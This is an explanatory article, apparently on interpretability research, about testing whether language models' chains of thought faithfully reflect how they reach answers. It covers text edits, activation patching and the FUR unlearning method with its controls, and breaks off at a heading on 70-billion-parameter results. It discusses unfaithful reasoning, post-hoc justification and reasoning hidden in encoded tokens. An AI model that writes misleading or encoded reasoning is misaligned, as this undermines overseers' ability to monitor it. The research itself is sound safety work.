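# Testing inside the network whether a language model uses its stated reasoning steps

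## The question and the parts of the network that can be changed

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a large language model writes before its final answer. The model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and usually answers multi-step problems more accurately when it writes out the steps. The text also looks like an explanation of the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on CoT treat it as a way of interpreting the model. They warned against doing so without further checks, because the answer may come from computation that the text leaves out.

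Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. Reading the chain cannot show whether it is faithful, because a chain can be correct and relevant without having affected the answer. Testing this requires changing something and checking whether the answer changes. The earliest tests of this kind changed the written text, while later ones change the network that processes it.

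### Tests that edit the text

The standard text edits come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, they sampled 100 chains of reasoning from a model with 175 billion parameters. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there. In a third, a model that was not given the question paraphrased the opening of the chain, to check whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

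Reliance on the chain varied widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues plotted how often a shortened chain still led to the original answer and scored each task by the area above the curve, where zero means the answer never changed. The score was 0.44 on algebra word problems and 0.02 on easy school science. Inserting mistakes into the chain gave scores of 0.52 and 0.07 on the same two tasks. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy almost unchanged. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model, which fits the idea that a model relies on its chain when it cannot do the task without one.

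Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) includes a metric that replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) disturbs a model's own chain at fixed points, then lets the model continue reasoning.

Two weaknesses affect all of them, and one example shows both. Suppose a model is asked "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?", a slightly different form of a question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026). The model writes one reasoning step, "Tesla died at the age of 86", and answers "radon". If we delete the step, the model may still answer "radon", because it can recall Tesla's age from its weights. We could see the same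 answer whether the model never used the sentence or used it while it was there and relied on memory only after it was deleted.

This possibility matters more now than it did in 2023, because models have become better at answering without written reasoning. If an answer stays the same after steps are deleted, that is now weaker evidence about whether the model used them. Greenblatt tested models on questions that require combining two known facts, with no written reasoning allowed. GPT-4 got 9.7% of them right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, and 60% when the prompt also contained a meaningless count from 1 to 300. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that, without writing any steps, the model can do mathematics that takes a person about 30 minutes.

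Inserting a mistake into the reasoning does not solve the problem. If the edited step gives Tesla's age as 79, the model may answer "gold", element 79, only because models rely heavily on whatever is in their context. The original sentence may have had no such influence. The model may also correct the error without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that computes the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and then adds 13, the correct value, to the other two sides.

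The other weakness is that an edited chain may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model would write. A model that reliably recalls Tesla's age would almost never write "79" there, so its reaction to the number may reflect the oddity of the text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that hand edits in decision-making tasks had small and unstable effects compared with letting the model rewrite the passage itself.

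### From a reasoning token to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at token position i after layer l is a hidden state, or activation, written here as h(i, l). Each layer updates it by addition, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set out:

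h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term a(i, l) is the output of attention, which draws on the previous layer's hidden states at position i and all earlier positions. Only attention moves information between positions, and no token receives information from later tokens. The term m(i, l) is the output of a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), which works on one position at a time. Meng and colleagues found evidence that the middle feed-forward layers play a large part in recalling facts, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the position where the model uses it.

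In the Tesla example, the model has the question and the text "Tesla died at the age of 86. Answer:" and must produce the next token. At "86" (treated here as one token), the layers build a state that encodes the number and, through attention to the preceding words, the fact that it is someone's age. At the colon, attention brings in that state and, from the question, the request for an element. Feed-forward layers combine the two into "radon", and the model's output comes from the last hidden state at the colon. This account is simplified, and real networks may also contain a second route. It starts at the name "Tesla" in the question, where feed-forward layers retrieve his age, and reaches the colon without passing through the written step, so deleting the step leaves this route intact.

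An experimenter can step in at three places:

- **The weights.** These are the numbers that training fixed and that stay the same from one question to the next. Further training can make Tesla's age harder for the model to recall. Such unlearning affects every use of the fact, including an answer the model gives with no reasoning at all.
- **The activations.** The experimenter overwrites the hidden state at "86" during a single run. The words and the weights stay as they were.
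- **The attention links.** The experimenter stops later positions from drawing on the positions of the step. The block has to cover all later positions and not only the colon, because the full stop after "86" may already have picked up the number and can pass it on.

### Activation patching

The most common way to intervene on activations is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run. Meng and colleagues used a version with three runs to find where a model recalls facts. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) later applied the same method to models' explanations of their answers.

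The clean run processes the normal text, and the experimenter stores its hidden states. The corrupted run processes a text that leads to a different answer. In the patched run the model reads the corrupted text again, but at one chosen position and layer the experimenter puts in the stored clean state and lets the rest of the computation proceed. For the corrupted text, replace Tesla with Thomas Edison, who died at 84, in both the question and the step. The right answer is then polonium. With y standing for the answer "radon", and with made-up probabilities, the runs might look like this:

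| Run | Name and number in the text | Change inside the network | Probability of "radon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Tesla, 86 | none | p(y) = 0.82 |
| Corrupted | Edison, 84 | none | p∗(y) = 0.02 |
| Patched | Edison, 84 | clean state from "86" placed at "84" | p_patched(y) = 0.62 |

The total effect of the corruption is p(y) − p∗(y), here 0.80. The indirect effect of the patched state is p_patched(y) − p∗(y), here 0.60. The indirect effect divided by the total effect is the share of the lost probability that patching this state restores, here 75%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports its results as this share. If a patch at the name in the question raised the probability only to 0.10, the comparison would suggest that in this run the number reached the answer mainly through the written step. The shares for different states need not add up to 100%, since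 one state can affect another.

The effect of a patch depends on the layer. Patching before the first layer is equivalent to replacing "84" with "86" in the text. At a later layer, the copied vector also contains what the clean run had computed at that position, while the written text still reads "84".

Effects in real models are smaller than in the table. Meng and colleagues measured an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The most influential single state, at the last token of the subject's name, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. They corrupted the runs by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend swapping in a second, similar prompt instead, partly because noise sometimes fails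 to remove the information. The choice of second prompt also limits what the test can find. Patching between the Tesla and Edison prompts picks out states that distinguish the two men or their ages, but it will miss the states that lead the model to name an element, since both prompts ask for one.

Patching can run in either direction. Copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether those states alone are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted states into the clean run tests whether the clean states are necessary to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

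Suppose the network can produce "radon" either from the written 86 or by recalling Tesla's age from the question. Corrupting the state at "86" then changes nothing, because the network can still recall the number, so the step appears unnecessary. But if both routes are disabled, restoring the step alone may be enough to bring back "radon". The opposite can happen when the network needs two pieces of information at once, such as the number and the request for an element. If the corrupted text differs in both, restoring only the number doesn't bring back "radon", even though the network needs the number to produce it.

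Some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) also act as backups. They do little until an experimenter disables another head, then take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If an experimenter removes a step, whether as words or activations, and the answer stays the same, that is therefore poor evidence that the model had ignored the step.

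A written step can be sufficient for the answer just because it states the answer. Supplying the step "So the element is radon", for example, produces the answer every time, although the step contains no reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) measures both properties for subsets of written steps, and it tests sufficiency by forcing the model to answer from the subset alone. It also screens for single steps that suffice by themselves, because they would spoil the sufficiency measure for any chain that contains them.

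### Three meanings of "used"

Even a clean result leaves open what it means for the model to have used a step. In the loosest sense, the model uses a step if its answer depends on hidden states computed at the step's tokens, whatever the words there mean. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a person in a room who must solve a problem written on a whiteboard, but who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add only one word before each reset. The added words must carry the work forward, but they need not describe it and may be in a private code. Levy and colleagues argue that a language model is in a similar position because it produces each new token with a fresh pass over the text so far. Implementations keep hidden states from earlier passes to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens.

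A model's internal states at filler tokens can improve its answers even when the filler text is meaningless. Lanham and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy when they replaced the chain of reasoning with rows of dots, but newer models do benefit from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a count from 1 to 300 came before the answer, and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked just as well. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of the open-weight model Kimi from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task of adding two recalled facts. Filler placed before the question gave no such gain. This would be expected if the model uses the extra positions to process the question, because positions before the question cannot attend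 to it. Blocking or overwriting the filler positions after the question could therefore change the answer, even though the text there doesn't explain how the model reached it.

A stricter sense of "used" requires the answer to depend on what the words mean to a reader. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show how this differs from depending only on the tokens. This sequence from counting problems begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each term is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead, subtract ten from each number whenever it reads the list, and arrive at 42. The program needs every number on the list, but a reader would think the fifth term was 24 when the program uses it as 14.

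That thought experiment shows only that such a code is possible. The paraphrase results of Lanham and colleagues are evidence against codes that depend on word choice, at least in their model, but a paraphrase that keeps the numbers would preserve the plus-ten code. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense. The way an answer changes after an edit is better evidence. If changing 86 to 84 turns "radon" into "polonium", the model has used the number in its ordinary sense. If the change produces some other wrong answer, the edit may only have disrupted the computation.

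The remaining sense concerns knowledge in the weights. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contextual faithfulness, how far the answer depends on the reasoning text in the context, from parametric faithfulness, how far that text matches the knowledge in the weights that the model uses to answer. Editing the text tests only contextual faithfulness, because it doesn't change the weights. To measure parametric faithfulness, Tutek and colleagues erase the content of a reasoning step from the weights and then ask the model to answer without writing any reasoning first. If the altered model wrote out its reasoning, it would probably produce a different chain, and it would be unclear whether the missing knowledge or the new text had changed the answer.

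The two kinds of faithfulness do not always occur together. A small model may reach "radon" only when Tesla's age is in the text, so its answer depends entirely on the text and there is no correct direct answer to compare. A stronger model may give "radon" directly and lose that answer once the age is erased from its parameters, yet copy the 86 from the text whenever it appears there. To connect the two kinds, Tutek and colleagues hypothesize that if a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, its internal reasoning is the same in both cases. They regard parametric faithfulness as the stronger guarantee, since a model cannot fall back on knowledge it no longer has. But their test observes only the direct answer, so applying the result to a run in which the model could read the written step depends on the hypothesis.

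## Unlearning a reasoning step and asking again

Tutek and colleagues call their unlearning test Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR). They apply it to multiple-choice questions, making the model unlearn one sentence of its chain of thought at a time. If the model's direct answer then changes, they count that sentence as faithful.

### The procedure

One of their questions was "Could George Washington's own speeches have been recorded live to a compact disc?" The reasoning chain has three sentences: Washington lived from 1732 to 1799, the first compact discs appeared in the 1980s, and the recording would therefore have been impossible.

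1. Ask the model for a direct answer. The prompt ends with "The single, most likely answer is (", so the next token should be the letter of an option. Read off the probability of each letter and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Ask the model to think step by step, add its chain to the prompt and ask for the answer again. If the two answers differ, drop the question.
3. Split the chain into sentences. Skip any that have fewer than two tokens belonging to content words, such as a stray "1." from a numbered list.
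4. Train the model against one sentence.
5. Ask the altered model for a direct answer, using the first prompt again.
6. Restore the original weights and move on to the next sentence.

The Washington chain therefore gives three altered models, each trained to unlearn a different sentence. The chain is not in the prompt when these models answer, so they cannot copy the unlearned fact from it.

### The training objective

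Tutek and colleagues unlearn a reasoning step with negative preference optimization (NPO), an existing method that lowers the log-probability of a text's tokens, but less strongly as the text becomes less likely. A language model learns a text by raising this log-probability. Training that simply reverses the process can continue until the model's output is useless, because log-probability has no lower limit.

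Let y be a content word in the sentence and x the text before it. The original model gives the word probability π_ref(y|x), and the model in training gives it π_θ(y|x). The NPO loss, averaged over the content words, is:

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

At the start r is 1, and training lowers the loss by making r smaller. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, which gives the same update as plain reversed training, and it approaches 0 as r does, which weakens the updates. Tutek and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the factor declines slowly. When a word has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the factor is still 0.77. With this setting the loss alone does little to stop the training, so the learning rate and the number of iterations matter a great deal.

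A second term protects the rest of the model's behaviour. For each target, Tutek and colleagues draw four reasoning steps at random from chains for other questions in the same dataset. On these retained steps they penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

L = L_NPO + D_KL(π_θ || π_ref), with the second term averaged over the retained steps

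Three further choices limit what the training changes. It targets only nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because targeting every word in early trials often left the models unable to write out reasoning at all. It leaves the attention weights unchanged and updates only the second of the two weight matrices in each feed-forward layer, the one that produces the layer's output. This fits the evidence from Meng and colleagues that feed-forward layers play a large part in recalling facts. The training stops after five iterations, each a single update on the one sentence, because five were always enough in preliminary experiments.

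### Checks and scores

Two checks accompany each run. Efficacy is the relative fall in the probability of the target sentence:

efficacy = (p − p*) / p

Here p and p* are the sentence's length-normalised probabilities before and after unlearning. For a sentence of n tokens, the usual normalisation is the nth root of the product of the token probabilities. Suppose a sentence has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.36, and its square root is 0.6. If unlearning lowers the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.15, the root falls to 0.3, so efficacy is 50%. If we divided each product by the number of tokens instead, the divisor would cancel out of the formula and efficacy would be 75%, the same as with no normalisation. Long sentences would then look more thoroughly erased than short ones because they multiply more probabilities together.

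Even high efficacy shows only that the model has become less likely to write that particular sentence. It may still be able to state the same fact in other words.

Specificity is the share of answers to other questions that stay the same after unlearning. Tutek and colleagues set aside 20 questions from each dataset to measure it. If the altered model gives the same answer as the original on 19 of them, specificity is 95%. For ten chains, they also measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and found it largely unchanged.

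The main score, ff-hard, is 1 if unlearning any single step changes the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the Washington model originally answers "no", and still answers "no" after unlearning the first or third sentence, but answers "yes" after unlearning the second. The chain then scores 1. The other score, ff-soft, measures how much the probability of the original answer falls when the model unlearns a particular step. If the probability of "no" falls from 0.70 to 0.25, the step scores 0.45. A negative score means that unlearning the step made the original answer more likely.

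Because ff-hard needs only one flip (a change of the chosen option), it gives the same result whether one sentence in the chain matters or all of them do. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a score for the share of steps that cause a flip, which would be one third in the Washington example.

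### How often the answer changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to 250 questions from each dataset, including the 20 they set aside. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. In Sports, the model judges whether a statement about sport is plausible. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, like the one about Washington. The published version also includes a fifth dataset, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

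For comparison, they ran Lanham and colleagues' add-a-mistake test, with GPT-4o-mini writing the mistakes. The table gives the percentage of chains in which at least one step changed the answer, with FUR first and add-a-mistake second.

| Dataset | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
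| Sports | 29.3 / 29.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

FUR changed the answer more often than inserted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 cells. The clearest exception is Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where inserted mistakes changed the answer more than twice as often as FUR. On a tuning sample of 30 TruthfulQA questions, FUR rates ranged from 46.7% for Phi-3 to 83.3% for LLaMA-3-3B.

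Tutek and colleagues take these results as a sign that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness, but some of FUR's lead may come from their weak version of add-a-mistake. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue its reasoning from the mistake, whereas Tutek and colleagues replace the original sentence with the altered one and keep the rest of the chain. In the Washington chain, a wrong date for the first compact discs would still be followed by the conclusion that the recording was impossible, and the model could copy its answer from there.

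FUR is also much slower. Unlearning every step for one model and dataset took about two and a half hours on average, and the full set of evaluations took nearly 18 hours. In Sun and colleagues' re-implementation, the test took about 20 minutes per question, compared with 3.88 seconds for add-a-mistake.

### How the strength of unlearning affects the result

The percentages in the table depend on how hard the training pushes. For each model and dataset, Tutek and colleagues tried several learning rates on 30 questions. They kept the rate with the highest efficacy among those whose specificity rounded to at least 95%. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge:

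| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Chains with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.000003 | 3.3% | 99.1% | 13.3% |
| 0.000005 | 13.1% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.00001 (chosen) | 35.2% | 97.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.00003 | 66.0% | 91.2% | 60.0% |
| 0.00005 | 75.7% | 81.2% | 70.0% |

The same model and questions can therefore give a flip rate anywhere from 7% to 70%. A flip rate means little without the efficacy and specificity of the unlearning that produced it, and the flip rates of two models are comparable only to the extent that their settings match.

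Efficacy and flip rate rise together across all models, datasets and learning rates, with a correlation of 0.889 in the latest version of the study and 0.935 in an earlier one. Tutek and colleagues argue that the chains are therefore generally faithful, since the answer changes more often when they erase a step more thoroughly. They also expect better unlearning methods to confirm that more chains are faithful. However, a higher learning rate also does more damage to everything else, as the specificity column shows, and the correlation would be high even if that damage caused many of the flips.

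At the chosen learning rate, unlearning one step changed about 2.4% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers to held-out ARC questions. In the main experiment, it changed the answer to the step's own question 19.8% of the time, about eight times as often. General damage to the model cannot easily explain a gap that large. But the unlearned step shares its subject and many of its words with its own question, and usually not with the others, so damage to the model's knowledge of that topic could also explain the gap. Unlearning an irrelevant sentence would help separate the possible causes.

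An answer may also flip because the model barely preferred it to the alternative, so that a small change to the weights switches it regardless of what the change removed. On Sports, LLaMA-3-3B had a direct accuracy of 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options, and 64.9% of its chains contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. LLaMA-3-8B had a direct accuracy of 82%, and 29.3% of its chains contained such a step. But low accuracy does not always go with frequent flips. Phi-3 answered only 62% of the StrategyQA questions correctly and had the lowest flip rate in the study.

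LLaMA-3-8B wrote about 4.4 steps per ARC question. If unlearning each step had an independent 19.8% chance of changing the answer, about 62% of chains would contain at least one flip, but only 39.6% did. Flips therefore cluster in certain questions. This clustering fits either account, since several steps may matter in those questions or the answer may be unstable under almost any change.

### New chains and human ratings

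The model could also flip to another letter without changing its reasoning. To check this, Tutek and colleagues had the altered models write new chains. For cases in which the altered model gave the same new answer with and without reasoning, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether the old and new chains supported different options. It judged that they did in 67% to 94% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset. In one example, one iteration of unlearning moved all the probability from the original answer to two alternatives, and the model argued against the original answer in its new chain.

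Tutek and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model had used the erased steps internally. It does show that unlearning affects more than the choice of a letter. But they selected only cases in which the reasoned answer had also changed, so we would expect the new chain to support the new answer. A model that picks its answer first and then writes a justification would also produce a new chain once its answer had changed. The result therefore does not show that the written reasoning determines the answer.

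They also tested whether people's judgments of the steps matched FUR's results. Fifteen volunteers, all graduate students familiar with language technology, rated 100 steps from the two LLaMA models on a five-point scale for how well each supported the model's answer. The correlation between their ratings and ff-soft was 0.15, rising to 0.27 after the researchers removed the steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely.

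The authors conclude that a step can matter to the model without looking important to a reader, as earlier work on other kinds of explanation had also found. The low correlation could also be due to noise. Only one person rated each step, so the study does not show how much two readers would have agreed, and the unlearning score varies with the learning rate. Either way, a high ff-soft score does not indicate that a person would find the step convincing.

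### Limits of asking for a direct answer

FUR can show that the direct answer depended on something the training removed, but not whether the original model used the step's tokens. Applying the result to the reasoned answer requires assuming that matching answers come from the same internal reasoning, so Tutek and colleagues drop the questions on which the two answers differ.

The restriction is reasonable, but it keeps only the questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, which removes those where the chain made the most visible difference. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the Washington question directly, then writes out the dates and changes its answer to "no". The written reasoning plainly had an effect, but the question has to be left out of FUR.

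Tests that remove the whole chain favor the opposite kind of question. If the answer with the chain matches the direct answer, replacing the chain with dots will usually leave it unchanged, so such a test counts the chain as unnecessary. Tutek and colleagues point out that the chain can still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and FUR can provide evidence on these chains. The two tests largely count different questions, so a percentage from one is weak evidence about a percentage from the other.

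The agreement rule can also shrink the sample considerably. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied FUR to questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer and the chain did not mention the hint. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 400 of 745 cases were usable, and unlearning changed the answer in 304 of them. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 3,155 of 4,570 cases were usable, and unlearning changed the answer in 809. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, only 122 of 2,503 cases were usable, largely because the model often wrote an empty chain when the prompt contained a hint.

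In these cases, the hint had changed the answer and the chain left it out, yet many of the chains still counted as faithful, with a score of 1. FUR requires only that at least one sentence in the chain affect the answer, so a chain can pass while omitting another cause. Sun and colleagues note more generally that unlearning reaches only the knowledge that the chain states. When they trained models towards higher FUR scores, the gains came from chains that stated relevant facts more explicitly. These chains give the experimenter more to unlearn, so the score may depend partly on how much factual content the model writes down.

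The method also suits factual reasoning better than arithmetic, because facts are easier to unlearn. Tutek and colleagues therefore chose questions in ordinary language. One can try to erase the date of the first compact discs without affecting much else. To erase the step "17 + 25 = 42", the training would have to either damage the model's general ability to add or change only how it handles the wording of that one sum.

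Unlearning a step that states the conclusion may directly affect which option the model chooses, because training against that sentence makes the words of the answer less likely in that context. In one of the study's examples, unlearning the sentence that gave the model's prediction lowered the probability of that answer. Since ff-hard counts a flip from any step, a chain can pass because of its last sentence even if the earlier sentences had no effect on the answer.

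### When the answer stays the same

Tutek and colleagues give three possible reasons why the answer might stay the same whichever step is unlearned. The unlearning may have failed, so that the model still stores the date when compact discs appeared even though it has become less likely to write the sentence stating it. The chain may be unfaithful, meaning that the model never used the date. Or the model may have an alternative explanation for "no", such as that nobody could record sound in the eighteenth century. In that last case, the date may still have contributed to the original answer.

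FUR cannot distinguish these cases, so the authors do not treat an unchanged answer as proof of unfaithfulness. They argue that a chain is very likely faithful if the answer flips, but that the method may miss many other faithful chains. If so, the percentage of chains with a flip is a lower bound on the percentage that are faithful, and more precise unlearning should produce more flips.

The score is too low when unlearning fails or the model reaches the same answer by another route, because both hide faithful chains. It is too high when answers flip for other reasons, such as damage to the model's knowledge of the topic, an answer that was already unstable, or suppression of the answer's own words. The score is a lower bound only if such false positives are rare. Efficacy and specificity cannot establish that, because neither measures what happens to the answer when the model unlearns a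 sentence it had no reason to use.

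## Unlearning unrelated or scrambled sentences as a control

In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, a paper from the ACL 2026 student workshop, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) repeated FUR with unrelated or scrambled sentences in place of the reasoning steps. If answers change in FUR because of the content of the reasoning steps, unlearning these replacement sentences should rarely change an answer. With LLaMA-3-8B, unlearning them changed the answer for more than a fifth of the chains.

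### The two controls

In the irrelevant-sentence control, the model unlearns a sentence unrelated to the question. For the question about Washington and compact discs, this might be a sentence about photosynthesis. In the shuffled control, it unlearns the original step with its words in random order, such as "discs 1980s the appeared compact first in". Shuffling breaks up the statement but keeps its topic and vocabulary, so this control can also detect damage to the model's knowledge of the topic, which unlearning an unrelated sentence would miss.

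Mitsuhashi and colleagues used LLaMA-3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and the same four datasets as the earlier comparison with add-a-mistake. They counted a chain as faithful if the direct answer changed for any step after any of the five training iterations. The table gives the percentage of chains counted as faithful when the model unlearned the real step, the irrelevant sentence and the shuffled step, in that order.

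| Dataset | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 68.2 / 36.4 / 56.6 | 40.6 / 22.3 / 27.4 | 14.2 / 13.8 / 12.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 69.6 / 41.7 / 51.8 | 43.1 / 23.9 / 28.9 | 25.0 / 17.8 / 16.0 |
| Sports | 63.1 / 62.5 / 50.0 | 26.9 / 17.0 / 19.3 | 26.8 / 22.2 / 23.2 |
| StrategyQA | 69.4 / 41.6 / 45.7 | 34.4 / 25.3 / 23.1 | 25.0 / 29.7 / 29.7 |
| Average | 67.6 / 45.6 / 51.0 | 36.3 / 22.1 / 24.7 | 22.8 / 20.9 / 20.4 |

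The real-step figures for the 3B and 8B models are all within four points of those Tutek and colleagues reported, so the controls probably apply to the original results too. In the 8B model, unlearning the real step changed more answers than unlearning the irrelevant sentence, by 18 to 19 points on the two science datasets and by 9 to 10 points on Sports and StrategyQA. In the 3B model, the difference on Sports was only 0.6 points. In the 70B model, unlearning either control changed more StrategyQA answers than unlearning the real steps did.

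The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 200 chains per dataset, a flip rate of 25% would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences at 70B could easily be noise. The average difference of 14.2 points at 8B is too large to be noise.

### Why the specificity check missed the problem

Specificity was above 95% in these experiments, which is good enough under FUR's rule, but it is an average over other questions and can be high even if a few answers are very unstable. For example, if 19 of the 20 held-out answers never change and the remaining one changes after any training at all, specificity is 95%. If that unstable question were the one being tested, unlearning an unrelated sentence about photosynthesis would flip its answer, and its chain would count as faithful.

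Damage can also be limited to one kind of prompt. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after it had unlearned entities from the Harry Potter books. It found almost no reliable differences on two sets of prompts. On a third set, which asked for completions about named entities, the altered model's text was slightly vaguer and less accurate.

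A further reason is that specificity gives a rate per altered model, while FUR produces a new altered model for every step and needs only one flip. As an illustration, suppose that unlearning any sentence has a 5% chance of changing the answer, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one flip in a chain of n steps is then

1 − 0.95^n

which is 22.6% for five steps and 40.1% for ten. With 95% specificity, FUR could therefore call 40% of ten-step chains faithful even if the model had used none of the steps.

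In the experiments, the flip rates for real steps, irrelevant sentences and shuffled steps all rose with the length of the chain, as this calculation predicts. Longer chains may also come from harder questions, whose answers are less stable to begin with.

Chain length could also explain much of the difference between the two smaller models. In Tutek and colleagues' data, LLaMA-3-8B wrote about 4.1 steps per chain on these datasets and LLaMA-3-3B about 7.4. A chance flip rate of 5.9% per step would give 22.1% over 4.1 steps, which matches the 8B model's result with irrelevant sentences. The same rate over 7.4 steps would give about 36%, which covers more than half the gap between the 8B model's 22.1% and the 3B model's 45.6%.

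The number of steps does not fully explain the flips. In the original study, LLaMA-3-8B had a specificity between 95.7% and 98.3% on these datasets. If the tested answers were as stable as the held-out ones, and flips were independent, only about 10% of chains would contain a chance flip. Some of the excess may come from the repeated checks during training. Tutek and colleagues average specificity over the five iterations, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues count a chain if a flip occurs in any one iteration.

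### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is to subtract the control rate from the real rate. For LLaMA-3-8B, with the irrelevant sentence as the control, this leaves 36.3 − 22.1 = 14.2 points. If chance flips are equally common in both conditions, 14.2% is the share of chains that flip only because of what the step contained. This excludes chains where the step's content would have flipped the answer but chance would have flipped it too.

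To include those chains, we need an assumption about how the two causes overlap. Let p be the flip rate for real steps, c the rate for the control and f the share of chains in which the content alone would cause a flip. If content and chance act independently, an answer survives only if it escapes both:

1 − p = (1 − f)(1 − c), so f = (p − c) / (1 − c)

For LLaMA-3-8B, f is 0.142 / 0.779, or about 18%. With the shuffled control, subtraction gives 11.6 points and the independence formula gives about 15%.

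The independence assumption is probably wrong too, because an unstable answer is easy to flip both by chance and by removing a fact the model used. If the two causes tend to affect the same questions, f is higher than 18%. In the extreme case, where every answer that chance would flip also depends on the content, f is 36.3%. The control measures how many flips would have happened anyway, but it can't identify which of the original flips were spurious.

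The choice of correction matters when comparing models. Before correction, the 3B model scores 31 points higher than the 8B model. Subtracting the irrelevant-sentence rates reduces this lead to 8 points, while the independence formula reduces it to 22.

### Objections to the controls

A defender of FUR could argue that the controls also remove knowledge the model uses, which would make the correction too large. Mitsuhashi and colleagues checked whether training against an unrelated sentence accidentally weakens the real step, and found that it had only 11% of the original efficacy on that step. Tutek and colleagues' average efficacy for LLaMA-3-8B on these datasets was about 39%, so the accidental effect would lower the step's probability by roughly 4%. When Tutek and colleagues tested different learning rates, settings that lowered it by 3% to 6% flipped 7% to 13% of this model's chains.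 Accidental weakening could explain perhaps half of the 22.1%, and only if all those flips were due to the content of the step.

Unlearning an unfamiliar sentence may change the weights more or less than unlearning one the model has just written, and the low efficacy does not rule this out. A stricter control would change the weights by the same amount in both cases.

The objection is stronger for the shuffled control. A reader can still work out from "discs 1980s the appeared compact first in" when compact discs appeared, and training against those words may weaken the same association in the model. Some flips in this control may then come from losing that association, so comparing it with the real step would understate that step's effect. On average, shuffled steps flipped more answers than irrelevant sentences did in the 3B and 8B models, which fits this explanation. But on Sports, the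 3B model's rate was 12.5 points lower for shuffled steps. Shuffled text is also unlike anything the model would write, so unlearning it may have side effects.

### The small difference at 70 billion parameters

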